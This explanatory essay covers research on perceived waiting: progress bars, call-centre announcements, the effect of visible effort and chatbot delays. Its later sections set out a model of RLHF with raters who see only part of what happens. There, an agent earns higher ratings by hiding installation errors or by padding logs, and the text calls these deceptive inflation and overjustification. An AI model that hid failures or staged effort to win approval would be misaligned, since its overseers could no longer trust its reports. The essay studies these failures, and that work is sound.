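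Harrison, Yeo and Hudson (2010), in *Faster progress bars*, measured how much time an animation seems to save, which a ranking like this doesn't show. They tested a different animation, moving stripes inside the filled part of the bar. The most effective stripes moved against the direction in which the bar was filling and slowed down as they went. UX Movement's *How to Make Progress Bars Feel Faster to Users* quotes the researchers' explanation that people judge motion relative to what surrounds it. A bar growing to the right therefore seems to grow faster when its stripes move left.

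University of Regensburg's *Studies breakdown and topic preparation* (2018), written by students planning a replication, describes the procedure for the four experiments. In one, 20 people compared seven striped designs two at a time, in every possible order, including each design against itself. In the last experiment, 16 people compared a striped bar with another bar to find when the two seemed to last equally long. After each answer, the program increased or decreased the striped bar's duration, first by a quarter of the original duration and then by progressively smaller amounts, over eight rounds.

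Harrison and colleagues reported that the best stripes cut perceived duration by 11%. A striped bar would have to run for about 5.6 seconds to feel as long as a plain five-second one. This is an illusion, since the computer finished no sooner, and on a five-second bar it amounts to only about half a second. The tests used bars of 5 and 15 seconds, so the same percentage may not apply to longer waits. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Progress Bar Blues* argues that no animation will cure the frustration of waiting five minutes for a bank statement to load.

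The earlier finding about acceleration has held up less well. Wang, Kang and Rau (2022), in *The Magic of Slow-to-Fast and Constant*, had 20 students compare five-second bars of varying speed with a steady bar. Over 40 trials, a program adjusted the length of the steady bar to find where the two seemed to last equally long. The bar that slowed down felt like 5.67 seconds. The bar that sped up felt like 5.10, which was not significantly different from the steady bar, so the study did not find the advantage reported in 2007. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. The 2007 participants chose the bar that felt "faster", which could describe its movement at the end, whereas the students chose the one that took less time.

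The table in the 2022 paper gives the slowing bar a formula that describes an accelerating one, and vice versa. It lists the slowing bar's length in pixels as 24x², with x apparently in seconds, but a bar following that formula would start from rest and speed up. The paper's discussion of the bars' final speeds suggests that the formulas were swapped only in print, but if the program used them as labelled, the result would be the opposite.

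A progress bar that slows down may still help keep people from quitting. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to abandon a task when the bar moved quickly at first, and a meta-analysis that found more patience with bars that start fast and then slow down. Those studies measured whether people carried on, not how long the time seemed. A designer who wants users to stay could therefore choose the opposite animation from one who wants the wait to feel short.

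### Announced waits in call centres

People on hold can't see the queue, so an announcement may be their only information about it. The announcement can change how long they think the wait will be, their opinion of the wait and whether they hang up.

*Closing the gap between perceived and actual waiting times*, a field experiment at a company's call centre, found that information about the wait made callers' estimates more accurate, while music made them less accurate unless callers could choose it. Callers with larger errors were less satisfied, which wasn't true of the customers in Boston. But the errors may not have caused the dissatisfaction, because callers with urgent problems also made larger errors, and urgency could easily make someone misjudge the wait and resent it.

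In the second of the 2002 telephone experiments, callers overestimated their wait less when they were told how long to expect. But some of the information about the wait and the queue made callers' opinion of the wait depend more on how long it seemed. So an announcement can correct someone's estimate and still leave them more annoyed by a long wait.

Call centres also record when callers hang up, so researchers don't have to rely on surveys. In *How Do Delay Announcements Shape Customer Behavior?*, Yu, Allon and Bassamboo (2017) first examined directly whether announcements changed callers' behaviour at a medium-sized call centre, but the results were ambiguous. They then built a model in which callers weigh the value of reaching an agent against the burden of waiting, and estimated that burden from when callers hung up. The estimated burden per minute was lower for callers who heard announcements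 associated with longer waits.

An invented example shows how this could hide an effect. Suppose reaching an agent is worth 10 points to a caller and each minute on hold subtracts 1 point. She expects to wait eight minutes, so she stays. If an announcement of twelve minutes changed only her expectation, she would expect to lose 12 points and would hang up. But if knowing the wait lets her get on with something else, and each minute now subtracts only 0.8 points, she expects to lose 9.6 and stays. The announcement has changed both her belief and her experience, but the call centre sees no change in what she does. Nobody asked the real callers how they felt, so the conclusion that they minded each minute less is an inference from their behaviour and depends on the model.

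The effect on behaviour was easier to see at other call centres. *Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers* (2016) found that callers who heard longer estimates hung up earlier, especially the less patient ones. In a study of telephone queues described by TechWell, callers who heard their place in the queue hung up half as often as those who heard only music or an apology, and they described the wait as much better. Knowing their place lets callers notice progress, even without an estimate of time. INFORMS's *New Study Reveals People Judge Lines by What’s Ahead* (2026) reports that the length of the queue, the speed of service and the wait so far can all affect whether someone stays.

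An estimate also gives callers something to compare the wait with. Yu, Allon and Bassamboo studied this at two call centres of an Israeli bank in *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements* (2021). When waits reached about 90 seconds or more, callers behaved as if waiting a minute longer than expected bothered them more than waiting a minute less pleased them. They did so with or without announcements, but accurate announcements could change what they expected. The researchers' simulations suggested that announcements improved the call centres' performance overall, but by less when callers were more sensitive to waiting longer than expected.

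Certainty may have some value of its own. *How Do People Respond to Wait Time Distributions?* (Kagan, 2026) reports online experiments in which 1,114 participants treated an extra minute of average waiting as a cost of about 10 US cents. The initial results also showed that people treated uncertain waits as more costly. If certainty does have value, a truthful estimate can make a wait less burdensome even when the wait is just as long and the person knows it.

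This makes hang-ups hard to interpret. A caller who hears "twelve minutes" and rings back after lunch may be better off than one who stays on the line, yet the call centre counts the call as abandoned. Announcing five minutes instead would probably keep more callers at first. But *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time* found that each minute past the announced wait raised the hang-up rate among remaining callers by as much as 52%. If 4% of them would otherwise have hung up in a given minute, about 6% would do so instead, after more than five minutes on hold.

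## Experiments on visible effort, from travel sites to chatbots

A wait can also affect what people think of the result. A customer who watches an assistant search the stockroom may value the shoes more than if the assistant had pulled them from under the counter. Online services mostly hide their work, or finish it before anyone could watch. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether people value a service more when they can see it working. They called showing customers the work "operational transparency". The labor illusion is the rise in perceived value when a service appears to exert effort, even if the result is identical. Their five experiments used simulated websites, which let the researchers control both the result and what people saw while waiting.

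### Watching a website search for flights

In the first experiment, 266 people used a copy of a popular travel site with an invented brand name. They all searched for the same trip and received the same flights at the same prices. One group got the list at once, and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar. Others also saw a changing list of the sites that the service was supposedly searching, with fares appearing as the search went on. Everyone then answered four questions on a seven-point scale about the quality of the service, whether they would use it, what they would pay for it and whether other people would approve of it. The average of the four answers was the measure of the service's perceived value.

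Perceived value averaged 5.36 with the visible search and 4.96 with the progress bar alone. The gap appeared at every length of wait and is a little under half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far ratings spread around their average. But longer waits generally lowered ratings, with or without the display, so the experiment is no evidence that waiting helps except by giving people time to watch the search.

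Buell and Norton then made people choose. In a laboratory, 118 participants used two rival sites that returned identical flights, one instantly and the other after 30 or 60 seconds. These are the shares who preferred the slower site:

| Wait at the slower site | With visible search | With progress bar only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

The display clearly made people more willing to wait. The evidence is weaker for the more striking claim that people prefer a visible search to instant results. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 30 people, so 62% is 18 or 19 people. A group with no real preference could easily produce a majority like that by chance. It is also odd that 42% chose a site that made them watch a progress bar for half a minute over one that showed the same flights immediately. Some of them may have taken even an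 unexplained wait as a sign of a thorough search, or they may not have cared much which site they chose because they weren't planning real trips.

### From effort to gratitude

The proposed explanation is that people who see the work think the service tried harder, feel grateful, and therefore value the service more. To test this, Buell and Norton asked 143 people how much effort the travel site had made and how expert and thorough it seemed. They also asked how positive, grateful and appreciative people felt towards the company, and called the combined answer "reciprocity".

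The same experiment tested a simpler explanation, that the display just shows people how much work a flight search takes. Some participants briefly saw a list of roughly 100 sites that the service was about to search, but didn't see the search itself.

| What people saw | Perceived value |
|---|---|
| Instant results | 4.76 |
| List of sites, then instant results | 4.97 |
| Progress bar for 30 seconds | 3.82 |
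| List of sites, then progress bar for 30 seconds | 4.49 |
| Visible search for 30 seconds | 5.13 |

Information made some difference, since people who had seen the list rated the 30-second wait higher than those who saw only the progress bar. But it doesn't explain the whole effect. People who watched the search valued the service more than those who saw the list and then waited, even though they guessed that it had searched far fewer sites, 28 on average compared with 53. The display didn't seem to work by reassuring people either, because those who watched the search felt no less uncertain than those who watched the bar.

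Buell and Norton estimated the strength of each step in standard deviations. A rise of one standard deviation in the display variable was associated with a rise of 0.23 in perceived effort, the same rise in effort with 0.58 in gratitude, and the same rise in gratitude with 0.68 in perceived value. Their product is about 0.09, so the route through effort and gratitude is fairly weak. The first step is the weakest and the only one the experimenters controlled. The other two are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. Someone who liked the site would probably call it thorough, feel positive towards the company and say the service was valuable, without any of these opinions causing the others. The data fit the explanation, but they can't establish that effort leads to gratitude and gratitude to value.

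### Three sites or thirty-six

If people value effort, more effort should presumably earn higher ratings. In the fourth experiment, 116 people waited 30 seconds while the travel site searched either 3 airfare sites or 36. The smaller search returned 15 results and the larger one 433, but the best offer was the same in both.

| | Progress bar only | Visible search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sites | 4.44 | 4.65 |
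| 36 sites | 4.47 | 5.16 |

Across both search sizes, the display raised perceived value from 4.46 to 4.89. It also raised satisfaction and people's intention to use the service again. The number of sites searched had no significant effect on any of these. With only a progress bar, searching twelve times as many sites raised perceived value by 0.03 points. People did notice the difference, estimating about 13 sites after the larger search and 7 after the smaller one. Watching the search also raised their estimates, from about 9 sites to 12, although the service had told everyone how many it was searching.

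A manager who is paid on ratings would learn from this to improve the animation before the search. Still, people may well reward extra work when they can see it. The display added 0.69 points when the site searched 36 sites and 0.21 when it searched 3, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. Buell and Norton found no significant difference between the two gains, but with about 29 people in each group, they could have detected only a large difference.

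### When the result is poor

The last experiment used a fictional dating site, "Perfect Match", instead of a flight search. In a laboratory, 280 people entered what they wanted in a partner, and the site reported 127 possible matches nearby. In the version with a visible search, it then displayed each characteristic the person had chosen while a counter ran through the 127 candidates. Everyone received a profile with a compatibility score of 96.4%, but the photograph varied. A separate group had already rated the photographs for attractiveness.

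| Photograph | Instant | Progress bar, 15 seconds | Visible search, 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 3.34 | 3.05 | 4.06 |
| Unattractive | 3.24 | 3.23 | 2.47 |

Showing the search made people's ratings of the service depend far more on the result. When the match came instantly, the photograph hardly affected ratings, but after 15 seconds of visible searching, people rated the service 1.59 points higher for an attractive match than for an unattractive one. For an unattractive match, visible searching significantly lowered perceived value compared with instant service, and after 30 seconds the average fell to 2.10. The gain for an attractive match was less certain, since chance would produce one that large about 9% of the time. With average photographs, none of the differences was significant.

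Buell and Norton compared this to an attentive waiter who brings horrible food. Visible effort removes the excuse that the service didn't try. An instant bad match might be bad luck, because the site may have taken the first profile it found. But if the site has apparently compared 127 people against your list of requirements, the bad match is the best it can do.

The flight experiments were more favourable to the display because travellers had less to go on. A traveller can see that a fare is reasonable, but she can't tell whether a cheaper one exists on a site that nobody searched, so the thoroughness of the search is real evidence about the fare. Buell and Norton cite earlier research in which people judged a service by how long it took when the outcome was hard to evaluate. People don't need such a clue to form an opinion of a photograph. Effort displays therefore work best when the result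 is acceptable or hard to judge, because people then have to infer its quality from something else. Inferring quality from visible effort is sensible as long as visible effort and real effort go together. In these experiments the two were unrelated, because the sites were simulations and the animation in the flight experiment ran faster or slower to fill whatever wait the experimenters had chosen.

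Participants also rated each service after a single search, without buying a ticket or meeting a match. The experiments therefore can't show whether the effect lasts over repeated visits, or after people learn that a faster site has the same flights. The benefits of visible effort began to decline after 30 seconds on the travel site and after 15 on the dating site. The paper suggests this is because people expect a dating site to be quicker, since it searches only its own database. It also warns that suspicion of manipulation can weaken the effect.

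### A chatbot that pauses

Chatbot answers are often hard to judge, especially for people who asked because they didn't know. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether a delay alone makes them seem better. In the study, 240 regular users of AI assistants in the United States completed three short tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Some did creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and others did advisory tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was considering a career change. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at the same pace for everyone. While they waited, participants saw a pulsing cursor, with no "thinking" label or other explanation.

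Ratings of how thoughtful the answers were averaged 5.76 out of 7 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness ratings were highest at 9 seconds, averaging 6.44, compared with 6.19 at 2 seconds. Delay explained less than 4% of the variation in either rating. The other five ratings, which covered trust, clarity, relevance, understanding and whether the answers met expectations, didn't change significantly. Delay also had no detectable effect on how many questions people asked or how often they copied the answers.

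The 140 people who had noticed a delay also described how it affected them. About 31% of them (43 people, or 18% of all 240 participants) took it as a sign that the AI was deliberating or processing. About 45% said it made little or no difference. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, including one person in the 20-second group who wrote that the response time "made me question if my internet cut off". Tan and colleagues worried that designers might exploit the tendency to read a delay as deliberation by using "performative deliberation", a simulated show of thought.

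The experiment was less tightly controlled than the flight searches. People wrote their own questions, so the groups received different answers, though from the same model. The researchers also dropped 63 people whose actual delays had run more than 20% over plan, which is a lot to exclude after random assignment. And the extra usefulness people reported at 9 seconds may have been partly real. Five people, all in the 9-second groups, said they had used the wait, for example to plan their next question. If others did so without mentioning it, the pause may have slightly improved what they got from the chatbot.

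### The same words, written out or all at once

The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a software fault on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the site began reusing answers to save money. When a visitor asked a question that the same model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to request a new answer or show a stored one. New answers appeared as the model wrote them, which took a median of 4.3 seconds. The designers meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but the fault shortened the pauses, so the median stored answer appeared in full in 0.3 seconds.

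In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that, among answers to the same question, showing a stored answer all at once cut its chance of winning a vote by about 26 percentage points, excluding ties. For 265 texts that visitors had voted on in both forms, the same words won 57% of votes when they unfolded on screen and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect, and less often called it complete. The site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent and reliable.

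This effect is much larger than that of any delay in the experiment with GPT-4o, but visible effort is only one possible explanation. Text that unfolds at a readable pace may be easier to follow, while people may skim a block that appears all at once. The contrast with the other answer also mattered. An instant answer's thumbs-up rate fell by 3.0 percentage points when the answer next to it unfolded gradually, and by 1.4 points when both were instant. Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose telling half of a group of readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If that weakened the effect, readers had probably been inferring effort from the pace.

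Many of the repeated questions were short and simple, such as "What is the capital of France?", and a single question accounted for 19% of the answers in the study. The penalty for appearing at once was 19 points for short answers and 48 for long ones. This would fit the idea that delivery matters more when an answer is harder to judge, but a direct test of whether the penalty changed with answer length was inconclusive.

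Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined 324,029 conversations in which both answers appeared gradually on screen, some more slowly because the companies running the models were busy. Slowness alone did not clearly improve an answer's chance of winning, which changed by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points when the answer took twice as long. The longer wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. In a separate collection of over four million ChatGPT replies, people were also less likely to continue after a slow one. Similarly, in the flight experiments, a display of work raised ratings and longer waits lowered them. The result doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word, whereas a busy server can delay every word.

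In all of these studies, an experimenter, a crowded server or a bug set the timing, not the model, so none of them shows that a model trained on approval learns to stall. In the basic form of RLHF it would have little opportunity, because the reward model scores only the text, so a slow delivery can't raise the score. Delivery could still distort the votes, for instance if one company's answers were more often replays. The policy controls the words of an answer but not the server's speed, and those words can include an account of its reasoning.

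### Displayed thinking

Many chatbots now show text about their "thinking" before they answer. This may be the intermediate text the model generated before its answer, a summary of that text, or a short statement of what the chatbot is trying to do, which need not describe any work at all. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds before the reply. One group read a promise of empathy in it, and the other read a promise of expert guidance. A third group saw no pane. GPT-4o wrote the advice from the same instructions in every group, so the promises had no influence on the advice.

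People who saw the empathetic pane rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49 out of 100, compared with 35 for people who saw no pane. The expert pane raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Neither pane significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again. The group without a pane also skipped the five-second wait, so the text, the wait, or both could explain these differences. Both pane groups had the wait, and people who saw the empathetic pane still rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness ten points higher than those who saw the expert pane.

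Some participants reacted much as the dating site's users had. One who saw the expert pane expected a strategic, personal reply but received something basic, and complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". But another, who saw no pane, felt that the AI had "put minimal effort into its response".

Showing an AI's reasoning can change people's decisions as well as their impressions. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), Chen, Gao and Liang had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", while others saw a short or a long version of the AI's reasoning. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants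 also had a score for personality fit, which they knew the AI lacked.

In those later rounds, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time after seeing the spinner, 81.3% after short reasoning and 81.7% after long reasoning. As with the 3 sites and the 36, showing work made more difference than how much was shown. The extra information improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 18.2 percentage points with the spinner, but only by 16.2 with short reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang concluded that the reasoning had crowded out people's own knowledge. Part of the shortfall may also be because the reasoning groups had less room to improve, since displayed reasoning had already modestly improved their accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was usually wise.

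Unlike a list of airlines, though, reasoning has content that may help people judge the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked for this in a case where people couldn't easily check. They gave school leavers difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted can be worked out from the accuracy figures in the paper:

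| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues concluded that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided explanations than for full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. They measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest among people who saw just the answer. Each group had 25 people, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, full reasoning seems to have given people some real information, and those who saw both sides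 of the argument accepted the fewest wrong answers.

Other studies tested whether people notice faulty reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They planted an error in some of the examples and asked 50 people to find it. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also mistook correct reasoning for faulty reasoning more often, and people who weren't very willing to check the reasoning trusted it highly. A developer who chose a format by asking users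 which they liked would therefore make errors harder to find.

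## Mathematical models of feedback from people who see only part

The experiments on visible effort changed what people saw and measured their opinions of the result, but nobody trained a system on those opinions. A mathematical model can show which behaviour would earn the highest ratings, assuming that people rate what they believe happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built such a model of RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. It is general enough to describe a hotel lift, which is an easier first example than software.

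### Four ways to deal with a slow lift

Suppose guests complain about a hotel's lift and the manager is considering four options. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are worse for the guest.

| Option | True value | Value as guests see it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −8 (wait 4, distress 4) | −8 |
| Faster lift | −7 (wait 3, distress 3, surcharge 1) | −7 |
| Mirror | −6 (wait 4, distress 2) | −6 |
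| False sign | −7 (wait 4, distress 2, lost chance to take the stairs 1) | −4 (wait 2, distress 2) |

The mirror halves guests' distress without shortening the wait or giving them any false beliefs. The sign shows a waiting time that is far too short. Guests relax when they read it, and when they fill in a feedback card later they still believe they waited half as long as they did. Some would have taken the stairs if they had known the real waiting time, so they lose a point without ever finding out.

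The mirror is the best option for guests, but the sign gets the best ratings, because guests overestimate its value by 3 points. The sign appears 2 points better than the mirror, so by the Bradley–Terry formula a guest comparing the two would choose the sign 88% of the time.

The mirror's advantage depends on counting distress as part of the outcome. If only waiting, money and the lost chance to take the stairs counted, the first three options would each score −4 and the sign would score −5. The model works with any definition of true value, so whoever uses it has to decide first whether distress counts.

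### From events to ratings

Lang and colleagues write s for the whole sequence of events and G(s) for its true return, which is its total value to the rater. The rater doesn't see s. She sees an observation O(s), such as a sign and then a lift door opening, and forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced it. The return as it appears to her is the average over those possibilities, weighted by her belief:

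G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

A guest who fully believes the sign therefore gives it −4. If she thought it had only an even chance of being right, she would give it 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−7) = −5.5, which is still higher than her score for the mirror. She would score the sign lower than the mirror only if she thought it had less than a one-in-three chance of being right.

A policy can lead to different events each time, so comparing policies requires averages. J is the average of G under a policy, and J_obs is the average of G_obs. In the hotel example, each option always has the same result, so J and J_obs are the two columns of the table.

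Lang and colleagues proved that, under several assumptions, RLHF favours whichever policy has the highest J_obs. They assumed that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with apparent returns in place of true ones. They also assumed that developers have unlimited comparisons, that the developers' algorithm treats the rater as if she had seen everything, and that the AI system does see everything. Real people are less orderly than this rater, but the researchers consider their assumption about her optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

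### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. A policy can raise its apparent value by making the first error larger or the second one smaller, and each has a bad version. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best:

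- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, one of the researchers illustrated both with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. If he sweeps the dirt under the sofa, the house looks cleaner than it is. If he keeps carrying his broom through the living room so his parents can see him working, they learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and he blocks the television.

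Theorem 4.5 in the paper connects these definitions to training. It compares a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. If observations are deterministic, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof depends on one identity. For any sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error is G_obs − G, because at most one of the errors is above zero. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

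average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

Switching from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right side, J_obs − J, grows. The left side must grow by the same amount, so either overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since J_obs has also risen. If underestimation falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, since J has fallen. In the hotel, replacing the mirror with the sign raises J_obs by 2 and lowers J by 1, and overestimation grows by 3. Nobody was underestimating the mirror, so this is purely deceptive inflation.

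The theorem's condition that the truly best policy isn't also among the best by J_obs is easy to overlook, and the version in the paper's appendix omits it. Suppose the hotel stops testing the emergency telephone in the lift, and guests assume that it works. The hotel is now worse but looks just as good as before. J_obs hasn't risen, so this isn't deceptive inflation as defined, and nobody was underestimating the hotel, so it isn't overjustification either. Training on ratings would neither encourage nor discourage this neglect. If the hotel spent the savings on flowers for the lobby, J_obs would rise and the neglect would count as deceptive inflation.

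The definitions leave out intentions, which Emmons told Filan was deliberate. A system may discover by trial and error that some behaviour earns better ratings, without any idea of what the rater believes, and the behaviour still counts as deceptive. This makes the definitions convenient for studying training, but broader than the everyday meaning of deception. Whether a policy counts as deceptive also depends on the choice of reference policy. If the best policy happened to teach people a great deal as a side effect, a policy that taught them less could count as deceptive just for leaving them with their old mistakes.

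### Hidden error messages

The main example in Lang and colleagues' paper is an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log of the results. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a command that discards error messages. A hidden failure subtracts an extra point, because the rater dislikes not being told.

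If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, she can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Suppose she considers these equally likely, and that the installation works half the time. The paper's formulas then give these averages:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
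| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training would select the policy that hides errors. When an installation fails with a visible error message, the rater sees a result worth −4. When it fails silently, she sees a result that might be worth 1 or −5, so she scores it −2. Although she suspects that the agent may be hiding an error, she still scores it higher than she would if she saw the error message.

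She would have to be more than five-sixths certain that silence meant a hidden failure for training to favour the normal log. At 80% certainty, hiding errors still scores 3.6, against 3.5 for the normal log. In simulations of the training with a range of beliefs and penalties, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

Greater suspicion causes a problem when the installation is unlikely to work. If it succeeds only one time in ten, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which has a true value of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values this policy at −4.4. Training instead selects a policy of trying to install CUDA without hiding errors, which fails nine times in ten and has an average value of −2.5. This is overjustification, since the attempt's only benefit is to show the rater that the agent isn't hiding a failure, which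 it wouldn't have been doing under the best policy either. With a more trusting rater, training would select the policy that hides errors. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads to the best policy.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and then a package called NumPy. A successful NumPy installation prints nothing by default, but the agent can choose to print a long, detailed log that the rater doesn't want to read. The agent gets a higher rating by skipping NumPy altogether if the rater is confident that silence means success, and by printing the log if she doubts it. With the values in the paper, an ordinary installation is better than either.

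Emmons agreed with Filan that one can see overjustification as a tax on caution, which people bear because they won't take an AI's work on trust. Filan compared it to costly signalling in economics, in which someone proves a quality by accepting a burden that others wouldn't. In RLHF, though, the agent gets its rating while the burden falls on the person who needs the proof, the rater, who gets a long log.

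### Correcting for what the rater can't see

Part of the trouble is that the algorithm interprets every rating as a verdict on what really happened. If developers knew what the rater believed, they could interpret her rating as a verdict on that. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations:

| Test | Ordinary RLHF | Allowing for the rater's limited view | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
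| CUDA works 50% of the time; rater 50% sure silence hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal log |
| CUDA works 10% of the time; rater 90% sure silence hides a failure | Normal log | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy works 50% of the time; rater 90% sure silence means success | Skips NumPy | Ordinary installation | Ordinary installation |
| NumPy works 50% of the time; rater 10% sure silence means success | Detailed log | Ordinary installation | Ordinary installation |

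The correction led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF in none. But the researchers attribute the success in the second case to luck, and the rater was a program whose beliefs they knew exactly.

In both CUDA cases, even unlimited feedback leaves some of the rater's values undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. If the rater considers the two possibilities equally likely, her ratings determine only their average value. Values of 10 and 10 fit her ratings perfectly, and so do 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors discarded. An algorithm that settled on the second pair would learn to discard errors even if it modeled exactly what the rater could see. In general, ratings can't distinguish two sets of values if the difference between them averages to zero under every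 belief the rater might form. In the NumPy example, her ratings determine the values completely, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

Small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values when there is no gap. If there is a gap, the correction can make things worse. In one example, some values that fit the feedback lead to a policy even worse than the one with the highest J_obs.

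Writing down a real person's beliefs is harder. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) argue that people can't realistically be expected to assign probabilities to entire sequences of events. They instead model a rater as judging features of what happened. In the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, developers who knew that the rater believed the grasp was real could attribute her approval to grasping. Lang and Forré proved that a rater's feedback determines her values if her beliefs about different observations are varied enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. They don't expect developers to know her exact features, so they propose using large AI models to build a set of features broad enough to include them. They had not tested this proposal.

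### Raters who know the policy

Lang and colleagues proved that J_obs equals J if the rater knows which policy the system is following, understands how its actions lead to results and updates her beliefs perfectly. Her estimates are then right on average, however little she sees, because her beliefs match the true frequencies.

In the CUDA example, suppose the rater knows that the agent always attempts the installation and hides any errors. She can then be certain from a silent log that the installation failed, so she scores it −5, and the policy's apparent value falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3. If she knows instead that the agent always stops after the drivers, the same silent log is worth 1, and she would correctly prefer a normal log, which is worth 3.5.

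To do this, she has to give identical logs different scores depending on which policy produced them. Raters in RLHF usually can't, because they don't know which policy produced an answer, and training keeps changing the policy. The researchers call the assumption unrealistic and include the result only as an aside.

A rater who doesn't know the policy might be able to protect herself by answering strategically. Emmons told Filan that some ways of forming beliefs lead to better behaviour than others, and that the team had thought about raters choosing among them with this in mind. Another example in the paper shows a limit to this approach. In everyday terms, a real repair occasionally ends in a visible breakdown, while a cosmetic one never does. When neither breaks down, they look identical. If raters prefer things that look repaired, training selects the cosmetic repair, because it looks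 right every time. If they prefer visible breakdowns, training selects those instead, so no consistent way of answering the comparisons leads to the real repair.

### Callers who distrust announcements

Customers in a queue can sometimes come closer to the ideal rater, because they can think about why a company is telling them something. *We Will Be Right with You* (Allon, Bassamboo and Gurvich, 2011) models delay announcements as a game in which the company chooses what to say and customers choose how to respond. Economists call such announcements cheap talk because they are free to make and don't bind anyone. *Cheap Talk in Operations* (Allon and Bassamboo, 2009) also points out that customers often can't verify what a company tells them.

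Take an invented call centre where the wait is 4 minutes half the time and 16 minutes the other half. Reaching an agent is worth 9 points to a caller, each minute on hold subtracts 1 point, and the company wants every caller to stay. If callers believe a "low congestion" message, they stay, so the company is tempted to play it all the time. Once callers realise this, they learn nothing from the message, so they expect the average wait of 10 minutes and hang up, even when the wait is only 4. The company loses callers whom an honest message would have kept. The message becomes believable again if the company also has a reason to turn callers away at busy times, for example because long calls on hold tie up its lines.

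A vague message can keep callers on the line even when they know it is vague. Suppose reaching an agent is worth 12 points instead. An honest company keeps its callers on quiet days and loses them on busy ones. If it says only that an agent will be with them soon, callers expect to wait 10 minutes and gain 2 points, so they always stay. Allon and colleagues found that companies may choose to be vague in this way to lure customers. They also found that the information companies give can range from simple messages about high or low congestion to the full state of the queue.

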